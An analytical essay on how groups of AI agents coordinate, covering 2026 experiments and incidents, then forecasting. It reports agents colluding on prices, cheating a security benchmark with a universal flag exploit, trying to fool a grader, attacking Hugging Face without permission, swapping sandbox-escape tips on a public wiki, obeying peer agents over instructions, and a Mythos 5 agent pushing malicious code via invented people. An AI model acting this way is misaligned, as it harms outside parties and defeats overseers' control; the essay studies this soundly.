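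In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a performance contest between the languages instead, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In one episode, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The agents had coordinated well, but their users might have preferred to choose the language themselves.

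### The same choice at the same moment

Agents can also agree too easily. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory, Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round three they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic doesn't break these results down by model, so they don't show whether newer models collude better, which would be bad for customers.

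Copies of one model easily match each other's actions because they share a policy, π(a | h), so only differences in their histories, h, can make them act differently. Agents that start the same job at the same time have nearly the same history. In an early version of the game-building project, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them named their working code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, even though they could communicate.

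In a test with a shared job queue, agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing this would have caused little trouble.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured the cost of identical choices in newer models. In their main test, nine agents each had one unfinished job and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's choices. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of finished jobs is

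min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Seven agents on A and two on B would finish eight jobs, but nine on A would finish only six. Agents with identical information can't arrange a seven-two split, but if each randomised, choosing A with about 74% probability, they would finish 7.4 jobs on average.

Server A had recently recovered from a failure, and the agents saw a record of a successful job there. Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then sent nearly every job to A and finished about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to use the smaller server and finished 4.9.

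Choosing A wasn't even in an agent's own interest. If the other eight choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of succeeding at A but is certain to succeed at B. The agents didn't know how many others were left, but telling GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 the number did not solve the problem.

Putting a different random number in each agent's prompt, with no instructions for using it, helped some models coordinate. Sol finished 7.25 jobs on average when the numbers differed but only 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same number, although almost the same share of its agents chose A overall. Different numbers also helped Gemini but had almost no effect on Luna and Haiku.

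This failure should be less common when agents can talk or come from different developers. Anthropic also expects real-world agents to vary more, because their histories will differ. But the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues gives little reason to expect that greater capability will remove the problem.

### Teams that are less careful than one agent

Earlier in 2026, researchers working with Anthropic found that teams of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this gap shrinks as models improve. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager divided up the work, and the coders couldn't message one another.

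In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, a program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to lower the cost. The other task was a news recommender, where the articles with the most views were mostly misinformation.

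The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's program scored on safety than the single agent's. For sepsis, the safety score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

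Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. From the sepsis results alone, a reader would conclude that teams become less safe as models improve, but the news results alone could suggest the opposite about the best model. With about 30 runs for each combination, the largest differences are unlikely to be noise.

Mythos Preview's score on the sepsis task rose by 84 points when Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager write a safety specification and made one coder responsible for the whole system's safety. The original teams therefore can't have caught more than about 16% of cases. Since reorganising the team was enough to produce a much safer program, the model was clearly able to write one.

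Sonnet 4.6's teams scored almost as well as the single agent, but they were still missing more than a few cases, since the same change raised their score by 19 points.

The researchers' main explanation for the teams' lower scores is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for those three behaviours.

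This is a correlation, since Srinivasan and colleagues chose how to organise each team but not whether its agents ran tests. The same behaviours accounted for much less of the gap on the news task, only 16%. Neither a group chat nor peer review reliably helped on either task.

### Separate agents for separate users

Those agents worked for the same client, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each user had a separate agent, and the agents shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four settings, these teams did worse than a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. The table gives the results for three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

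| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merging code before a deadline | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

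Opus 5 scored higher than Sonnet 5 with separate agents in all three rows, but splitting the work lowered its score more than Sonnet 5's in two of them. These results therefore don't show that a stronger model loses less by working in a group. At the clinic, when information about each patient arrived over several calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was the best coordinator of the five models tested, at 93%, but also had the largest drop, to 57%.

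Much of the trouble came from agents that did nothing. In the budget setting, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size.

Other failures had more to do with the software than the models. In the group orders, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before paying in only about half to two-thirds of cases. When the researchers reran orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 46% succeeded without any changes, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages.

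At the clinic, messaging lowered Opus 5 teams' scores by 11.5 points compared with teams that couldn't message but could still read shared patient notes. Three simple instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the messaging teams' score from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's score. The agents could evidently do the work but didn't do it by default.

Some of the loss may also come from agents putting their own users first. Paliskara and colleagues score most of the settings by the total benefit to the group, and an agent can lower that total while doing what its user wants.

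### Does coordination follow from intelligence?

Anthropic concludes from its August tests that making models more intelligent or aligning them individually doesn't naturally lead them to coordinate. The claim about alignment is well supported. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the same models alone and in teams, and the teams often accepted harm that a single agent would have tried to fix.

Anthropic's own results don't support so strong a claim about intelligence. Mythos 5 was far better than the other models at pooling scattered facts and far better than the oldest ones at ending fights, and newer models merged much more of their code. In these tests, an agent benefits from working out the other agents' information, goals or upcoming changes, and better reasoning should help with that. It may not help with the problems in two other tests, where the sepsis teams failed because no member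 took charge of the whole program and the agents choosing servers failed because they all reasoned alike. However, this explanation is based on only a few tests, and it doesn't account for Mythos Preview's small gap on the news task.

Where newer models do coordinate better, greater capability may not be the cause. Outsiders can't see which models had joint training, and the August study doesn't mention it. Mythos 5's results would look the same whether they came from greater capability or from practising group discussions or conflicts during training. If they came from practice, they would be weak evidence about models trained differently, and a later model could lose the skill, as later Claude models went back to lying in the vending simulations after Opus 4.8 had stopped.

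A trend line fitted to these tests wouldn't have a meaningful slope. The cleanest comparisons, such as Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5, have only two points each, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. On scattered facts, all the models except Mythos 5 fall between 17% and 36%, so the slope would depend almost entirely on that one model. The tests can't be combined into a longer series either, because Anthropic left Mythos 5 out of the game-building project and Srinivasan and colleagues tested neither Mythos 5 nor Sonnet 5.

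The data points support a direction of change for some skills over about six months. Newer models merge more of their work, and Mythos 5 is much better than the oldest models at pooling facts and making peace, though it was not the newest model tested. The data points show no direction for the safety of teams compared with single agents. Running the scattered-facts test on later models such as Fable 5.2 would help most. Scores near 85% would suggest a lasting change, while scores near 30% would suggest that something particular to Mythos 5 caused the jump.

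## Coordination that nobody asked for: the incidents of 2026

The tests described so far put agents together on purpose. But in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were each supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages during a security test. Over five days they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose systems they had no permission to enter.

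*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them study the records on its premises and published its own account the same day.

In the security test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so an agent can receive an impossible task without knowing it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

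### Five days in July

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same internal service and could read text it left there. It left a message asking them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a universal cheat within four hours.

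By the next morning, the agents had taken on different roles. A new agent had introduced itself, with the same impossible task as the board's founder but a much larger token budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The new agent became the main organiser and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of the work it assigned them. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

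The agents also developed rules for shared equipment, using words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner". On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent, apparently independently, had the same idea because the main board had become too crowded. By the next day, other agents were copying it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were.

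These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Others overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause. Several confidently but wrongly predicted when their machines would next restart.

The agents' worst mistake was to conclude from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already knew how to produce. Hundreds of agents accepted the belief in this grader without testing it, much as pairs of agents in Sun and colleagues' study accepted a partner's answer without reworking it.

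Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work. They had no control group, so extra computing power could account for some of this. But extra computing power can't let an agent learn how the scorer handled its own submission, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks so that others could find out. The agent that first proposed these experiments prepared one, but removed it minutes before submitting because the risk to its own score seemed too high.

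On 11 July, an agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. The higher figure describes 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. It leaves out agents that looked at the board and left, so it overstates how readily a typical agent would join.

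### Earlier messages, in May and June

This was very fast in interaction time, but the coordination really began before 8 July. OpenAI traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day. By 26 May, agents were using information from the notes to get internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

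A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The agents were communicating again about a day later.

OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed. The agents that met in July had empty histories, but their shared weights may have been shaped by weeks of practice. The three-hour figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly agents without such practice would organise themselves.

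A separate set of OpenAI agents had meanwhile been posting on public websites. They had ordinary web-search tasks and were supposed to read the internet, not write to it. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates their first attempt to use a wiki to 11 May, their first successful post on DseWiki, an obscure German programming site, to 24 May, and their busiest period to the week of 16 June. The agents asked for answers, pooled the ones they had and swapped advice on getting around restrictions.

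Four outside researchers made this public in September. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives totals of 18,000 messages and 3,700 self-chosen names, while the published dataset, according to TechSpot, contains 14,666 edits and 3,103 names. An agent could use several names, so neither number of names is a count of agents. By Ars Technica's totals, each name posted an average of about five times in six weeks, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent in five days in July. Fortune (2026) later reported that researchers had found traces of such agents on a dozen more sites.

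OpenAI has acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident". According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company had not disclosed it the way it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face because it considered the episode misaligned behaviour, not a security incident.

The search tasks show that agents can start colluding without being assigned to hack anything. It is less clear why they colluded, because the researchers could read the agents' posts but not the reasoning behind them.

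The two groups may also have had something in common, since Mowshowitz thinks the wiki posts explain why agents in July began their messages with "zz". Wijk and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, which is that the letters put a message at the top of the list that agents saw, and the founder of the July board may have copied them from a name it had come across.

### Did sub-agent training cause it?

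OpenAI blames the unauthorised communication on training in which its models delegate work to sub-agents and talk to them through an official tool. On this view, the models learned that talking to other agents is useful and kept doing it in tasks where OpenAI had not allowed it. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI also thinks working as sub-agents taught its models to defer to other agents.

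In one episode, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its instructions didn't cover an outside company. A second agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

Sub-agent training could also explain why agents gave away so much. Jha and colleagues' agents tended to stop sharing their numbers when each agent was rewarded only for its own answer and its number helped only its teammates. Agents trained on a shared score have a reason to keep sharing.

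But the agents expressed interest in the scorer more often than deference. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or following a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences the agent.

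Training may also have rewarded the behaviour directly. OpenAI says agents sometimes used improvised channels during training even without the official tool, and that training reinforced this. If an agent found an answer on the message board and scored well, the update would have made its whole approach more likely, including checking the board. In that case, OpenAI was accidentally doing a form of joint training with individual rewards.

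OpenAI's review of one training run fits either account. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Anderson would find a side effect of sub-agent training less worrying than a general strategy that agents learn because it raises their scores. A laboratory could change its sub-agent training, but almost any task can reward an agent for getting outside help.

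### Impossible tasks, imitation and human habits

Persistence is the best-supported explanation for which agents went looking for help. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. The agent that wrote the note of 12 May also had an impossible task.

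This is still a correlation. Agents with impossible tasks keep running longer, which gives them more time to find a message board. Persistence may also explain only part of why an agent would help strangers with different tasks. Many agents believed the scorer would disqualify them for having already seen their flag, so they had little to lose by risking their own runs. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to risk its run on an experiment, then concluded that its own chances were "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

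Imitation could explain how the attack spread. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Yet the agents that joined on 11 July had also just learned that a method worked, which would have given them a reason to join even if no other agent had. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuading. He cites an experimental study by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) that found the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent, but he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

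Agents could also restrain their peers. When one agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

The last explanation is that the models were copying people. Their earliest training, on human text, included many forums where strangers ask for help and programmers claim tasks. Copying would explain why the conventions looked familiar and why two agents could invent the mailbox separately. It can't by itself explain why serious unauthorised communication rose during reinforcement learning, because the model had already learned from that text before reinforcement learning began.

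These explanations are compatible. An impossible task could lead an agent to look for help, and its training could then determine how it treated the other agents it found. There is much better evidence about which agents looked for help than about why they were so generous.

### Would other laboratories' agents do the same?

The explanations make different predictions about other companies.

| If the main cause was | The same behaviour should appear |
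|---|---|
| Sub-agent training | where laboratories train models to delegate, and most strongly in the models with most of that training |
| Accidental reward for using message boards | wherever agents in training can leave notes that others find |
| Persistence on impossible tasks | wherever agents can run for a long time without an acceptable way to give up |
| Imitation of peers | wherever agents can see one another's work, with most of a group joining at once |
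| Habits from human text | in capable models from every laboratory, even with little reinforcement learning |

The closest comparison is a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran 122 times in July with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across ten runs, that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code.

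One Mythos 5 agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Agents in other runs found and used these. This was the same kind of behaviour as at OpenAI, but in another company's model and on a far smaller scale.

Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These counts aren't reliable evidence of a difference between the models, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from a single agent's line of activity, and later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

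The case partly supports the persistence explanation. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. But in others, the agent went beyond the exercise even though it had the instructions it needed.

It is unclear from the Mythos 5 case whether sub-agent training is to blame, because no one has confirmed how Anthropic trains its models. Anderson thinks it probably uses a similar method. If so, the case fits OpenAI's explanation; otherwise, that explanation is at best incomplete.

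Two other results suggest that many models are ready to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models secret tools in two games and openly described the tools as unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Accepting an offer is much easier than building a secret channel, so this shows a willingness to collude but not the ability to organise it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a group of Google DeepMind agents that started cheating on mathematics problems.

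These are only the incidents that somebody noticed. To compare laboratories properly, researchers would also need to know how often agents could have colluded but did not, and no laboratory has published that figure.

### What the investigators could and couldn't see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read came from the last week of that period. That left out the first notes in May, the public wikis and agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. How the behaviour arose in training was also outside the agreed scope, so the investigators can't confirm or refute OpenAI's explanation. They also couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

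OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning and withheld some numbers, including the size of the agents' budgets. The investigators say that none of the unexplained redactions mattered to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

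The investigators' understanding changed considerably as they got more data. After the second visit, when they had records from about 285 agents, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been. The final set of about 1,300 records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. No person could read that much in the time available, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They caught some of its mistakes and expect they missed others. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The message counts are probably reliable, but the accounts of motives are less so.

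Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Wijk and colleagues found another that stayed out of the attack entirely, and one that carried on but avoided destructive steps. This restraint was rare in the records they examined. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

Nobody has published a count of the refusals, and the right comparison group is unclear. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If it launched 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of the total. Most of the others probably never found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused.

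No published experiment has isolated the cause. The closest is a test that OpenAI ran afterwards. Giving the model the instructions and software that customers get could reduce its tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but the test measured break-ins rather than communication, and it did not vary the model's training.

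A better experiment would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practised working with sub-agents. Both would then face solvable and impossible tasks, with a shared place to leave notes. If sub-agent training caused the coordination, the copy that had it should send more messages even on solvable tasks. If persistence caused it, both copies should send more messages mainly on impossible tasks. Hiding the other agents' posts in some runs would show how much imitation adds. OpenAI has the models and records to run this experiment, while outside researchers would have to start with much weaker models.

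## How far a surprising result should move a forecast

Anyone surprised by the July message board, or by a team of tiny models that learned to share numbers in 200 updates, has to decide how much to change their forecasts. Surprise alone is a poor guide, because someone who has never thought about a subject can be astonished by a result that was consistent with every reasonable view of it.

### What "priced in" means

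The phrase "priced in" comes from financial markets. If traders expect a company to report record profits, its share price rises before the announcement and may hardly move when the results come out. Similarly, a forecast that already assumed small teams would learn simple exchanges around now shouldn't change much when they do.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, discuss whether AI's poor judgement and imperfect alignment will delay the automation of coding. Those problems already reduce the speed-up that programmers get from AI. A forecast that extends the measured speed-up therefore already accounts for them, unless judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill.

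Much of the s³ result was foreseeable too. As Zarov and colleagues point out, researchers had shown by 2022 that a standard learning algorithm could do well at StarCraft battles when the agents shared weights and received only a team reward. The algorithm matched methods that estimate each agent's contribution. The new finding was that language models could learn an exchange this way in so few updates, starting from a 3% success rate.

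In November 2026, many people brought their forecasts forward after METR reported from inside Anthropic that AI progress there had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they should have made a large part of that change months earlier, because the companies had already described the pace of their internal work. If he is right, the forecasts moved as far as they did partly because they were already out of date.

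### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that a forecaster wants to predict when trained teams of agents will reliably beat the same agents working separately on long jobs, such as large software projects. She gives a probability of 0.2 to a fast scenario (by the end of 2027), 0.5 to a middling one (2028 to 2031) and 0.3 to a slow one (later).

Then she reads about s³. She asks how likely it was, under each possibility, that she would see such a result by now, and settles on 0.6, 0.25 and 0.05. Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers:

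new probability = (old probability × chance of the result) / total

| | Old probability | Chance of the result | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.48 |
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.26, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of fast emergence more than doubles, but middling emergence is still slightly more likely.

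Only the ratios between the chances affect the update. The result was 12 times as likely under fast as under slow, a likelihood ratio of 12, but only 2.4 times as likely under fast as under middling. If the forecaster had thought the result fairly likely in every case, with chances of 0.6 under fast, 0.5 under middling and 0.45 under slow, her new probabilities would be about 0.24, 0.50 and 0.27. They would barely differ from her old ones because her forecast already accounted for almost all of the result.

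If the date had passed without such a result, her original numbers imply that her probabilities should have moved to about 0.11, 0.51 and 0.39. A forecaster who moves towards "fast" after every success but never moves back during quiet months will end up expecting fast emergence whatever happens.

Bayes' rule also doesn't show a forecaster when the right hypothesis is missing from her list. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated from METR's report that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They made a new forecast using only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later again, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was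 slower than in most of the histories they had kept. They then looked for mistakes in the model itself, which is sensible when every version of it gave the observation a low probability.

### Four corrections

The example treats s³ as one fair test that the forecaster happened to see. Real evidence reaches her in a messier way.

Results from similar methods are not independent evidence. If she read three papers like s³ and multiplied by the same probabilities each time, she would put fast emergence at 85%. But Jha et al. and Zarov et al. both give every agent credit for the collective result and train one shared set of weights. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes another method, DrMAS, that also scores attempts relative to others at the same question. Once one such method works, a second success is much less surprising.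 If the probabilities of a second success given the first were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the probability of fast emergence would rise only from 46% to 49%.

Researchers tend to publish striking successes and leave failures unpublished. Suppose ten groups try, and each has a 0.6, 0.25 or 0.05 chance of success in the fast, middle and slow cases. Even in the slow case, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Someone who hears only about a success should then put fast emergence at 25%, rather than the 46% that would be right if only one group had tried. This is the best-of-N problem again, with research groups in place of agents. Nobody knows how many groups tried to train teams and gave up, though some papers report failures, such as the maze teams that learned little without demonstrations.

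Public evidence also lags behind events inside laboratories. The unauthorised coordination at OpenAI began in May 2026, but the public learned of it only in July and August. According to Anderson, OpenAI's researchers described the agents' hidden channels on 5 August, a day after AISI announced its own incident. Clark was still covering a newly discovered OpenAI message board in September. A forecaster who searched the public record on 30 June would have found no reports of the coordination and moved her forecast towards "slow". She should have treated the lack of reports as, at best, evidence about what had happened by the spring.

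The lag can also mislead a forecaster in the other direction. The three months of headlines are mostly about events that happened between May and July, so they aren't evidence of three months of acceleration. Joint training may be further along than academic papers suggest. Zarov and colleagues note that the training of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model combines a team reward with a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay.

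Finally, a result in a toy task is weaker evidence about hard tasks. Four agents can learn to exchange numbers even if nobody works out how to score a team's contribution to a month-long project. The forecaster's 0.05 probability of seeing this result if cooperation emerges slowly therefore looks too low. Raising it to 0.2 makes the final probability of slow emergence 20% instead of 6%.

| What the forecaster assumes | Fast | Middling | Slow |
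|---|---|---|---|
| No result yet | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| One result, as in the example | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Three such results, all independent | 85% | 15% | under 1% |
| Two results that share a recipe | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| At least one success among ten groups | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| One result, but in a toy task | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| At least one success among ten groups, in a toy task | 21% | 50% | 29% |

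The forecast in the last row is almost the same as the one she started with. It probably overcorrects, because ten groups using much the same method would tend to succeed or fail together, so they count as fewer than ten independent attempts. But a result like s³ seems to justify raising the probability of fast emergence by several percentage points rather than doubling it.

### How forecasters have done

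Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

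He also faults his own forecasting. In 2025 he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, and AI solved one in September 2026. He blames two mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%.

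Forecasters did better in other reviews. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the typical forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and 20 points too low on a third. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was slower than they had expected at fixing bugs in real software.

| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
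|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Survey scored by Epoch AI | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Cybench, security tasks | Survey scored by Epoch AI | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Major unsolved maths problem | AI researchers | about 2054 | September 2026 |
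| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described month by month how AI might start to automate its own research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. By February 2026, measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A note added in July put it closer to 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. An event that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months at 65% of the pace and about 27 months at 75%. By November, however, the project judged that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

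This fits with Todd's finding. The scenario was one of the fastest detailed forecasts, so progress could be slower than it described and still faster than nearly all other forecasts. Its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it more likely than not, were later.

Older records are also mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI scientists about six years later and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. An analysis for the funder Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd's scorecard shows a similar split, since most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

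### Cotra's two surprises

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July incident, has been surprised twice in 2026, in rather different ways.

Cotra's earlier surprise, described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), concerned single agents. METR measures an agent by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. In January the record was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra had guessed 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March she expected more than 100 hours by December.

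Cotra changed her forecast before any result had fallen outside her range, because the record time horizon had reached half her year-end figure with ten months to go. Her new guess assumes a faster trend as well as a higher starting point. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months takes about three doublings, or one every 3.3 months or so, whereas horizons had previously doubled a little less than twice a year. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra relied more on the model's results on the tasks themselves. It had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take people over eight hours.

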